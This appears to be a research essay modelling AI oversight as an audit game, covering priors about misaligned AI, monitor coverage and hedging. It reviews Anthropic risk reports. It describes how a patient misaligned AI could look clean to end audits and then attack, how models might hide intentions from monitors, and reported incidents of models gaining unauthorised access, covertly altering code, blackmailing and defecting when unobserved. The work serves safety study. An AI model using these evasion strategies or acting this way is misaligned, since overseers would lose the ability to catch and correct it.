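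A Bayesian overseer may need fewer draws, but the number depends on its prior. Its expected loss depends only on its average estimate of m, so it can stop auditing determined AIs once that average is below 0.1%. Suppose two overseers both start with an average of 1%, but one gives that estimate the weight of a single observed system and the other gives it the weight of 100. With beta priors, the first needs 10 clean draws to get below 0.1%, and the second needs 901.

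Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe the same sensitivity in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. A prior based on the old agent, whose risk was 0.15%, puts it at 0.11%. Several standard "noninformative" priors also give results that differ from one another, so the data alone don't determine the estimate.

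They also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced no false positives in about 13,000 tests. The probability that she had the disorder is about 2% if the false-positive rate is set to the rule-of-three limit, and about 5% if it is set to the average of a carefully chosen posterior distribution. An overseer that overestimated its monitor's false-alarm rate out of caution would likewise take a real alarm too lightly.

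### Copies of one model

The rule of three requires independent draws of a type. If training fixes the type, 3,000 copies of one model are a single draw, however many tasks they complete. For n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%. If the 3,000 systems came from 30 training runs, 100 from each, n would be 30 and the limit would be 9.5%.

Experiments on reliability show that copies of the same model can fail on largely the same tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Replacing one agent with a different model significantly reduced the dependence between their failures. Choosing the replacement from another company made no significant further difference.

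Separate models are not fully independent either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. These results concern ordinary errors, and nobody yet knows how strongly misalignment is correlated across models. But similar data and training methods could plausibly produce similar goals as well as similar mistakes.

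Collecting more data doesn't help if the overseer is wrong about how the observations depend on each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when someone estimates a system's reliability with an incorrect model of dependence, a larger sample can narrow the interval around the wrong value until it excludes the right one. An overseer that treated copies as independent would make this mistake. Going from 3,000 clean copies to 30,000 would lower its calculated limit from 0.1% to 0.01%, even though it would still have seen only one draw from the distribution of types.

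### Updating on a single system

The overseer may care less about the distribution than about the one system in front of it. Bayes' rule then works most simply with odds. If the AI is either aligned or determined, each piece of evidence changes the odds that it is determined as follows:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + ln(likelihood ratio).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the AI is determined, divided by its probability if the AI is aligned.

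Updating on evidence multiplies the overseer's prior odds, so if those odds are wrong by some factor, the updated odds are wrong by the same factor. Suppose the overseer starts at a probability of 0.05% when it should have started at 1%. Its odds are 1 to 1,999 instead of 1 to 99, or about 20 times too low. After any amount of evidence, they are still about 20 times too low.

Strong evidence can still make the error harmless. If a test result is 1,000 times more likely from an aligned AI than from a determined one, both starting points end up far below 0.1%, and both lead to no audits. But an overseer that starts at 1% needs evidence about ten times more likely from an aligned AI to fall below 0.1%, and one that starts at 0.05% needs evidence about twice as likely from a determined AI to rise above it. If the evidence falls between these two levels, the overseer that started at 0.05% audits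 nothing when it should audit everything.

How hard it is to shift the odds by a factor of ten depends on how a misaligned AI behaves. If it attacked at every opportunity, a single clean action would rule it out. If it attacked at random on one action in 1,000, the overseer would need about 2,300 clean actions. If it behaved exactly like an aligned AI in every test, the likelihood ratio would always be 1, so no number of tests would change the odds.

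The overseer also has to know how correlated its tests are. Suppose an AI passes ten tests, and each pass is twice as likely from an aligned AI. If the tests are independent, the combined factor is 1,024, and a 1% probability of misalignment falls to about 0.001%. If all ten measure the same thing, the combined factor is 2, and the probability falls only to 0.5%, which calls for full auditing. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of mistake. Studies of an AI's safety share assumptions and methods, and if AI systems do the research, those systems also share weights and training data. A safety assessment that gets these correlations wrong can be badly overconfident even if every study in it is correct.

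In *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) stresses the importance of how much future evidence will settle, as well as how likely scheming is now. Probability theory requires an overseer's current probability of scheming to equal the average of the probabilities it might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If the overseer's current probability is 1% and it expects a 95% chance that testing will lower this to 0.1%, it must also expect testing to raise it to about 18% on average in the other 5% of cases.

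### An AI that misleads the learner

Most learning results, including those of Bollini, Personnat and Balcan and their colleagues, assume a myopic follower, which considers only the current round. Against a myopic AI with one of the three listed types, learning adds little loss overall. With m at 0.05% and d at 1%, auditing one action at a rate of 0.49 has an expected loss of about 5.8, which is 5.1 more than auditing at 0.5. But both misaligned types attack at 0.49, so if the AI behaves, it must be aligned and the overseer can stop auditing. Avoiding those audits makes up for the extra loss of 5.1 within seven further actions.

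A patient AI could exploit this test. If the deterrable type knows that one clean action will end the audits, it behaves once, then attacks when it chooses. If some later action lets it do damage of 1,000,000, the expected loss is 10,000, and the overseer would have to save on audits for more than 13,000 actions to recover it.

This problem also arises in pricing. A patient buyer knows that paying a high price will lead the seller to charge it again, so the buyer holds back. In their No Learning Theorem, Albert and colleagues show that no pricing policy that adapts to such a buyer does better than offering the best single-round price every time. They also show that pricing is an exception. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, where a fully strategic follower keeps one type throughout, the probability that the leader can gain by learning approaches one as the number of possible types grows.

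This result offers limited reassurance to an overseer that distrusts its prior, because it concerns the leader's average payoff under a known prior. Albert and colleagues note that learning generally doesn't help a leader that wants the best worst-case payoff. Randomly drawn payoffs also don't capture that, in AI oversight, every misaligned type would probably want the overseer to mistake it for an aligned one.

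One remedy is for the leader to react slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a follower that values each round at γ times the one before, with γ below 1. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the leader waits D rounds before using what it sees, the follower can gain at most γ^D/(1 − γ) by misleading it. To bring this down to 0.01, the leader has to wait 66 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 917 rounds if γ is 0.99. If the AI cares as much about the distant future as about the present, no delay is long enough.

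Gan and colleagues consider an attacker that imitates another type for the whole game. In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets that it values equally, while the attacker gains 3 from the first target and 1 from the second. If the defender knew this, it would guard the first target three quarters of the time. The attacker acts as if both were worth 1, so the defender learns to guard them equally. This doubles the attacker's expected gain, from 0.75 to 1.5, and doubles the defender's expected loss, from 0.25 to 0.5. Guarding both equally also minimizes the defender's worst-case loss, so the defender could have chosen it without learning anything.

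In their countermeasure, the defender begins by announcing a rule that fixes which strategy it will play for each type the attacker might appear to be. The attacker sees the rule and then chooses which type to imitate. For a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the rule that preserves, in the worst case over types, the largest share of what the defender would get from a truthful attacker. Under this rule, no attacker gains by imitating another type. In simulated games, the rule made little difference when types were drawn at random, but it helped a great deal when the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, since attackers of other types want to imitate that one.

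A misaligned AI would probably imitate a different type, an aligned AI, because the worst-case policy in the audit game is full auditing, which no misaligned AI wants. Gan and colleagues also assume that the attacker never drops its disguise. An AI that imitated an aligned one forever would do no harm, so the danger to the overseer is that the AI later stops imitating, which their model leaves out.

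The overseer can still use the idea of committing to a rule. It could promise always to audit at least half of all actions, however clean the record, and to audit everything after the first attack. A clean record then gains the deterrable type nothing, because it never leads to fewer audits. The overseer loses the 0.5 per action it could have saved by learning that an AI is aligned. A patient determined AI could still wait for the action where it can do the most damage, and auditing half of all actions would stop that attack only half the time.

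## How wrong priors about misaligned AI may be

Each of the four positions suits a different size of error in the prior. In the running example, an overseer can safely trust its best estimate of m, the share of determined AIs, if the error is too small to put the true value on the other side of the 0.1% threshold, but not if the true value might be 100 times higher. Nobody has measured m for real AI systems, so an overseer can only judge the likely error indirectly, from how developers form their priors, how outside reviewers assess them, and how far published estimates disagree.

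### Where a developer's prior comes from

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed whether its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage the organisations that use them. The report's argument starts with a claim, headed "Prior expectations", that any model trained with Anthropic's current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals. "Coherent" means that the model would pursue its goal across many different situations and try to keep anyone from discovering it. Both a deterrable AI and a determined one could fit this description.

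Anthropic's case rests partly on experience with earlier models. It had deployed them widely, some for high-stakes work, and would expect to have seen warning signs if any had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities, so Anthropic expected it to be similar in alignment. This inference holds only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs while many people were looking for them. Anthropic concedes that a model might do nothing noticeable for months to avoid getting caught, but considers this very unlikely at current capability levels, because less careful models should have failed visibly first.

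Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score every reinforcement learning environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage power-seeking or broad influence over the world. The grader failed to run on a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18. The most likely remaining source of dangerous goals was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored and may generalise from this to worse behaviour. The scores are useful evidence about obvious incentives, but because the grader was itself a Claude model, they should be less reassuring to someone who doesn't already trust Claude models.

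The last line of evidence comes from attempts to create misaligned models on purpose. One such model misbehaved only in some settings, and seemed to have a general tendency to misbehave rather than a goal. Models that Anthropic had trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted to lying when pressed. In another project, researchers used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, and then needed further adversarial training to stop it from confessing. A small accident therefore seems unlikely to produce subtle, coherent misalignment. However, most of these experiments used models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were less capable than Opus 4.6.

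Two months later, much of this support had weakened. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, whose capabilities had grown more than in previous releases. Anthropic therefore gave less weight to its experience with earlier models, and wrote that the capability gap significantly limited its confidence in the experiments with deliberately misaligned models. A prior based on similar past systems is least reliable just after a large jump in capability, when a mistake could also do the most damage.

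A later discovery also weakens the argument from experience. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained this case, and Anthropic found it only in August. The case is little evidence about hidden goals, because the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But it shows that a serious incident could go unnoticed for seven months, so the absence of known warning signs in February was weaker evidence than it seemed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, which restores some of that evidence's strength.

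### What a verbal rating leaves open

Anthropic summarises its conclusions in words. The series began in October 2025 with a trial run by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and reached "low" with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August:

| Date | Main models | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
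| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

The August report, which has the most explicit structure, defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent. It divides the main part of that risk by kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think its models have, such as a willingness to work around restrictions to finish a task. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive or context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

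| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

For each kind of AI, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would miss. An overseer therefore can't infer m from the risk rating alone. In the audit game, the expected damage from determined AIs is mL(1 − x). This is 0.1 per action both when m is 0.01% and the overseer audits nothing, and when m is 1% and the overseer audits 99% of actions. Both risks could be rated "low", but if the overseer in the second case stopped auditing because of that rating, the expected damage would rise to 10 per action.

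Phrases such as "very unlikely" cover wide ranges of probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, a standard for US intelligence analysts, defines "very unlikely" as between 5% and 20%. Anthropic may well mean something much lower, but even 1% would be ten times the audit game's threshold of 0.1%.

The judgement that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" is also stronger than any of the four judgements that support it. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with adversarial training and the details of the training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". Combining these into "very unlikely" is reasonable only if the four lines of evidence are largely independent.

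Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" mainly because of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The institute tested Mythos 5 and other models with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. It ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts and raised the rating as a precaution, although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

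So the new rating probably doesn't mean that Anthropic's best estimate of m rose. It resembles the choice of an overseer that keeps its best guess but widens its ambiguity set. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the new rating is right, because uncertainty about the model of risk would be enough for him to rate the risk "low" even if he accepted each of the main claims. He also points out that Anthropic rates one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so the total could hardly be lower than that.

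### The claim that models can't hide

Most of the August argument depends on its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with these capabilities could deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on, for instance by planning harmful actions without any trace in its visible reasoning. If models lack them, earlier models that looked aligned probably were, and the alignment assessment would probably have caught a misaligned Mythos 5. Otherwise, a misaligned model that hid carefully could produce the same record as an aligned one.

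Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also lists the possibilities that models change suddenly with scale and that they recognise tests more often than it thinks. The four supporting judgements are less independent than they look, because an error about covert capabilities would weaken at least two of them, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment.

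The evidence for the claim is that models do badly on tests of whether they can reason opaquely, leave things out of their visible reasoning or disguise their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he is sceptical of this evidence because a model that could hide its intentions might also hide that ability. The trend isn't reassuring either. In February, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to, though not good enough to overturn Anthropic's conclusions.

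A clean record is also weaker evidence that a model is safe when monitors read little of what it does. Anthropic argues that a model trying to do harm would probably have to try several times, and that monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. But coverage varies widely. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor reads all the extended reasoning from common agent setups, while another reads 25% of those setups' impactful tool calls, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of the rest. If a monitor samples 25% of actions at random, a model would have to take 11 harmful actions before the monitor had a 95% chance of reading at least one, and the monitor would still have to recognise it as harmful. At 0.2%, the model would have to take about 1,500.

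In one incident, an agent outside the monitored systems deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against. An accident like this is easy to notice, but a model that wanted to stay hidden would avoid causing one.

### Agreement for a different reason

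METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the first one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a separate report on Opus 4.6, judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in some places.

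In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that catastrophic risk from misalignment had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

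This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers could judge whether the report's argument was coherent, but had little opportunity to check its factual claims.

The reason for a "low" risk rating matters to an overseer as much as the rating itself. Suppose 10% of systems are determined but can do only 2 units of damage per unaudited attack. The expected damage without audits is 0.2 per action, so at an audit cost of 1 the best policy is to run none. If the next generation has the same 10% but can do 1,000 units of damage, the expected damage is 100. The first generation's risk was low because each attack could do little damage, so the low risk was not evidence that m was small. An overseer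 that treated it as evidence would enter the second generation with a prior that was too low by a factor of 100 or more.

Limited capabilities may not keep the risk down for long. METR had much more access to private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

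### Estimates in numbers

Few people have estimated the probability of scheming. Joe Carlsmith did so in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He gave a subjective probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, given that the AI had goals and was sophisticated enough to scheme. The estimate predates every model in the table of ratings, so it is best read as a careful writer's judgment before there was much direct evidence. It also doesn't specify how a schemer would respond to audits, so it doesn't translate directly into m or d.

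A much wider gap appears in the forecasting study that Lohn discusses in connection with belief functions. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25%, 250 times the skeptics' 0.1%. These are forecasts of extinction or a comparable disaster, not of scheming. A skeptic might expect scheming to be common but easy to contain, and would reach 0.1% by giving scheming a 25% probability and a 0.4% chance of leading to catastrophe. Someone else might consider scheming rare and worry about war or misuse. The 250-fold gap shows how far apart informed people can be about AI risk in general, but it is not a suitable range for m.

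The evidence collected since 2023 should have moved Carlsmith's figure. How far depends on the probability h that a misaligned model would get through an alignment assessment unnoticed. If aligned models always pass, a clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by h. The table compares his starting point with a more optimistic one of 1%:

| Probability of misalignment before the assessment | After, if h is 20% | After, if h is 5% | After, if h is 1% |
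|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.33% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

The highest result is about 600 times the lowest, although both overseers have seen the same clean assessment. If every misaligned AI is determined, these figures are estimates of m, and an overseer should audit fully at four of the six. Someone who starts at 25% could stop auditing only if h were below about 0.3%.

The claim about covert capabilities sets a lower bound on h. If a misaligned model with strong covert capabilities would always pass, h is at least the probability that a misaligned model has them. If the overseer puts this probability at 5%, a clean assessment should reduce the odds of misalignment by at most a factor of 20, however many tests it contains. The probability must also be conditional on the model being misaligned, and such a model may be more capable of hiding than an average one.

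These inputs are only illustrative, but reasonable choices of starting point and h can change an estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred. An overseer that allows for an error of only a few tenths of a percentage point around its best guess is probably assuming more knowledge than anyone has.

### Does an AI have a fixed type?

The errors discussed so far are in the probabilities the overseer assigns to each type. The audit game also assumes that an AI has the same type in every high-stakes action. But the August report's definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes, applies to single computations in particular contexts, so the same model can be aligned in one task and misaligned in the next.

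Evidence from 2026 mostly supports this looser picture. In tests that Anthropic reported in February, Opus 4.6's behaviour varied with the setting. When instructed to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly in a test with several agents, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the others. It also sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. Changing the prompt reduced these actions in coding tasks, but not when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface.

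In the audit game, only the audit rate can change what an AI does, so an overseer whose prior contained only the game's three types would have no reason to look for differences between tasks.

The April update on Mythos Preview suggests how such differences can arise. A model may learn bad behaviour in its first phase of training, and later training may leave it in place in some situations. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as agents. It doesn't expect such behaviour to be coherent or strategic, but thinks a situation that triggers it could, in rare cases, also give the model a good opportunity to do harm.

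In case studies that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues published in the summer of 2026, frontier models acting as agents in simulated high-stakes settings covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts in ways that would affect later outcomes, and coached whistleblowers. It is hard to see one goal behind all of these failures. However, the studies describe selected failures in experimental scenarios, so they show that models can behave this way but don't measure how often they do. They also don't rule out that a particular model has a stable goal that only some scenarios bring out.

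A model with a consistent moral objection to certain research might sabotage that research and work normally on everything else, so its behaviour would vary without any change in its values. Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective shows that training can produce a coherent goal, at least when researchers work hard at it. The models in *Training Natural Schemers* that defected when a cue suggested nobody was watching were context-dependent in the same way as a deterrable type.

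Formally, an overseer can always keep fixed types by having each type specify what the AI does in each kind of situation, but the number of types then grows quickly. If an AI can be aligned, deterrable or determined in each of ten kinds of work, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible types, and nobody has useful evidence about most of them. Alternatively, the overseer can drop the assumption that each system has one type and let m be the share of actions on which an AI attacks regardless of audits.

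Expected loss in the audit game is the same under either reading because it is linear in m, but the readings differ in what the overseer can learn. If the type is fixed, thousands of clean actions by copies of one model count as a single draw. If misalignment varies from task to task, each clean action on a new, randomly chosen task is closer to a separate draw, and the 3/n limit falls much faster. So a developer with many transcripts has much better evidence against frequent context-dependent misalignment than against a hidden, fixed disposition.

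This works only if the tests include the contexts that matter. Mowshowitz objects that the AI might be misaligned only when it is confident that it isn't in training or a test, or when it has an opportunity to gain a great deal. Such contexts are inherently rare in testing. He therefore doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, and thinks it might even be more dangerous.

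The readings also differ in what the overseer can do. Suppose safety research makes up 5% of high-stakes actions, and an AI attacks on one in ten of those and on no others, so that it attacks on 0.5% of actions overall. An overseer using a single audit rate would have to audit every action, losing 1 per action. If it knew that the attacks occurred only in safety research, it could audit only that and lose 0.05 per action. If it audited a different 5% of actions by mistake, it would lose 5.05 per action. When behaviour depends on context, the overseer can be wrong about where an AI is misaligned as well as how often.

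### Evidence that would narrow the range

The most useful number to estimate is probably h, the chance that a misaligned model goes unnoticed. Developers can do this by planting known cases of misalignment and counting how many their assessments and monitors catch. Some of this testing already happens. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

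Such tests would have to be much larger to support the smallest values of h. Showing with 95% confidence that h is below 1% would take about 300 independent planted cases, all of them caught. Someone starting at 25% would need to show that h is below 0.3%, which would take about 1,000. The planted cases are also only as well hidden as the people who plant them can make them. If a future model is better at hiding than those people are, its h will be higher than the tests suggest.

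Comparing matched tasks could avoid part of this problem, because it would measure the quality of the work and wouldn't need a monitor to recognise bad intent. A developer could give a model equally difficult tasks under different framings, such as ordinary product work, research that would restrict the model's successors, or work for a competitor. If the model behaved differently under some framings, the overseer could audit more there. The method can still fail if the model recognises the comparison as a test, or if it sabotages only a few tasks that no test resembles.

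Outside reviewers with more access could also narrow the range. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future reviews to have different terms from theirs, and METR's November review drew on extensive private data. Evidence from several developers would help too, because it would come from more than one training process. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment that covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

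Developers could make their judgements easier to check by stating them as probabilities, such as a 2% chance of finding a certain kind of covert behaviour in their next model. Others could score these forecasts once a developer had made many of them. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, which would allow two to four rounds of forecasts a year. Scoring forecasts of observable incidents would show whether a developer tends to be overconfident about its models, but it wouldn't reveal the share of models that are misaligned and never caught.

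More ordinary clean transcripts would help least, because a misaligned model that expected monitoring would produce them too. Evidence of misalignment can be far more informative. If an overseer starts at 1% and sees behaviour that is 100 times likelier from a misaligned model than from an aligned one, its estimate rises to about 50%. A clean assessment with an h of 20% lowers the 1% estimate only to 0.2%, and at that level the overseer in the audit game should still audit everything.

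## What it costs to hedge against a rare adversarial type

An overseer that can't rule out a large error in its prior can protect itself by auditing more than would be optimal under that prior. The hedging cost is the extra loss from doing so if the original prior was right. In the two-type game, an overseer that believes the share of determined AIs, m, is 0.05% would run no audits. Full auditing would then have a hedging cost of 0.5 per action. If m is really 1%, full auditing reduces the loss by 9 per action compared with no audits.

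Hedging is worthwhile if 9p is greater than 0.5(1 − p), where p is the probability the overseer gives to the 1% case. That requires p to be above 0.5/9.5, or about 5.3%. In general, if hedging saves S in that case and loses H otherwise, the break-even probability is H/(H + S).

The 5.3% threshold is equivalent to the earlier 0.1% threshold, since a 5.3% chance of 1% and a 94.7% chance of 0.05% average 0.1%. It therefore stays the same if 1% of AIs are deterrable and the overseer starts by auditing half the time. In that case, moving to full auditing costs only 0.25 but also saves only 4.5.

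The break-even probability rises quickly with the cost of an audit:

| Cost of one audit | Hedging cost if m is 0.05% | Saving if m is 1% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 16% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 100% |

The probability needed to justify hedging also depends on how bad the feared case is. With audits at 1 again, an overseer worried that m might be 0.2% would save only 1 by hedging in that case, and would need to give it a probability above 33%. If m might be 10%, full auditing would save 99 in that case, and a probability of 0.5% is enough.

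Auditing only some of the actions doesn't lower the break-even probability in the two-type game. Auditing half of them, for example, halves both the hedging cost and the saving, so the break-even probability is still 5.3%. Partial auditing has a better ratio of saving to cost than full auditing only if it deters some type of AI from misbehaving.

### A fixed number of audits

In these calculations, the overseer can run as many audits as it likes. If the number of reviewers is fixed, guarding against an attacker takes their time away from other work, and ordinary mistakes go uncaught as a result.

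Suppose an AI does coding tasks and office tasks, and the overseer can audit all of one class or split the same number of audits between the two. Without audits, honest accidents cause an average loss of 4 a day in coding and 1 a day in office work. There may also be an attacker that makes one attack a day in whichever class has fewer audits. An attack that gets through causes a loss of 1,000.

| Share audited, coding / office | Loss from accidents | Added loss if the AI is an attacker |
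|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 75% / 25% | 1.75 | 750 |
| 50% / 50% | 2.5 | 500 |
| 25% / 75% | 3.25 | 750 |

An overseer that considers only accidents puts every audit into coding. Spreading the audits evenly raises accident losses from 1 to 2.5 but halves the damage from an attacker. If α is the probability that the AI is an attacker, the even split is better when 500α > 1.5, or α > 0.3%. Both losses change linearly between the first and third rows, so no split between those two is better than both.

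The overseer runs the same number of audits in every row, so the downside of hedging wouldn't show up in its audit budget. It would appear only in the accident figures, where it might look as if the AI had become less reliable.

The hedge is more valuable if it deters the attacker. An attacker that holds back whenever at least half of each class is audited would do no harm under the even split. The split would then prevent the full 1,000 in harm, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.15%.

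Hedging is harder to justify when there are more classes, because the attacker needs only one weak spot. Suppose there are ten classes, one with accident losses of 4 and nine with losses of 1 each, and still only enough audits to cover one class. Spreading the audits evenly covers 10% of each class. Compared with auditing only the class with the largest accident losses, this raises accident losses from 9 to 11.7 but reduces the loss from an attack only from 1,000 to 900. Hedging is then worthwhile only if α is above 2.7%.

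### Allocating AI audits as a security game

Kim and colleagues propose treating this kind of problem as a security game. They note that the US Coast Guard has used such games to schedule patrols, and credit the approach with saving the US government more than $100 million.

The proposal covers three stages of an AI system's life. During training, the defender decides which human feedback to check for tampering. Before release, the defender divides human experts and weaker AI models among domains such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be frequent but minor, while medical errors may be rare but serious. The game determines how much effort each domain gets, and the reviewers look for failures with the usual methods, such as trying to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. In deployment, the defender chooses which model to trust with which task.

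The attacker is usually not a scheming AI. Kim and colleagues want to draw attention to the people and institutions around a model rather than attribute agency to the model itself. In the evaluation game, the adversary can represent either someone who exploits lightly monitored areas or uncertainty about where failures will occur.

These two readings call for different allocations, because accidents don't shift to whichever tasks are audited least. In the two-class example, an overseer that treated accidents as an opponent would minimize the larger of the two accident losses by putting 80% of its audits into coding and 20% into office work, leaving a loss of 0.8 in each. Its total accident loss would be 1.6 instead of 1, and the extra 0.6 would come from guarding against an opponent that doesn't exist.

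Kim and colleagues call choosing the prior a central unsolved problem. The defender needs payoffs and "priors over failure modes" that make the allocation reflect tail risk (rare, very large losses) as well as average error. The two-class example shows why this is hard. The overseer could get the figures of 4 and 1 from records of past mistakes, but using those figures alone, it would assign every audit to coding. Whether it should spread the audits depends on whether α is above or below 0.3%, and ordinary error records contain almost no information about that.

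Kim and colleagues' example of poisoned training data has the same feature. They cite findings that about 250 corrupted examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, however large the dataset. If a developer checked a random 1% of the data and recognised every corrupted example it saw, it would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. But it would remove only two or three of the 250, so the check is valuable only if a single discovery leads to a much wider search.

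Kim and colleagues also list other obstacles: models and adversaries change over time, human and AI reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, and many tasks have parts that fail in combination. In deployment, nobody knows the true risk profile of each model on each task, so the defender would have to learn it while the system was running. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not compute an allocation, so it does not show what a defender would give up by hedging in AI audits.

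### False alarms

An audit in the running example always recognises an attack. In practice, a cheap automated monitor often reads an AI's actions first and sends suspicious ones for closer review. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) distinguishes a monitor's miss rate, the share of misbehaviour it fails to flag, from its false alarm rate, the share of harmless behaviour it flags.

If attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1%. At a base rate of 0.05%, a million actions include 500 attacks, and the monitor flags 475 of them. It also flags 9,995 of the 999,500 harmless actions, so only about 4.5% of its alerts are correct. At a base rate of 1%, 49% of its alerts would be correct. An overseer that is wrong about the base rate will therefore also be wrong about how likely an alert is to be correct.

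The prior also determines how suspicious an action must look before it is worth reviewing. As with audits, a review that costs k and stops a loss of L pays when the probability of an attack, given the monitor's score, is above k/L. In terms of the score's likelihood ratio, the overseer should review an action when

likelihood ratio > k/(L − k) · (1 − m)/m.

With k at 1 and L at 1,000, the ratio must be above 2 to justify a review if m is 0.05%, but only above 0.1 if m is 1%. In the second case, the overseer should review even some actions whose scores point towards innocence. If k is 50 per review, the thresholds rise to 105 and 5.2. An alert from the example monitor has a ratio of 95, so with k at 50 the overseer should ignore it if m is 0.05% and review it if m is 1%.

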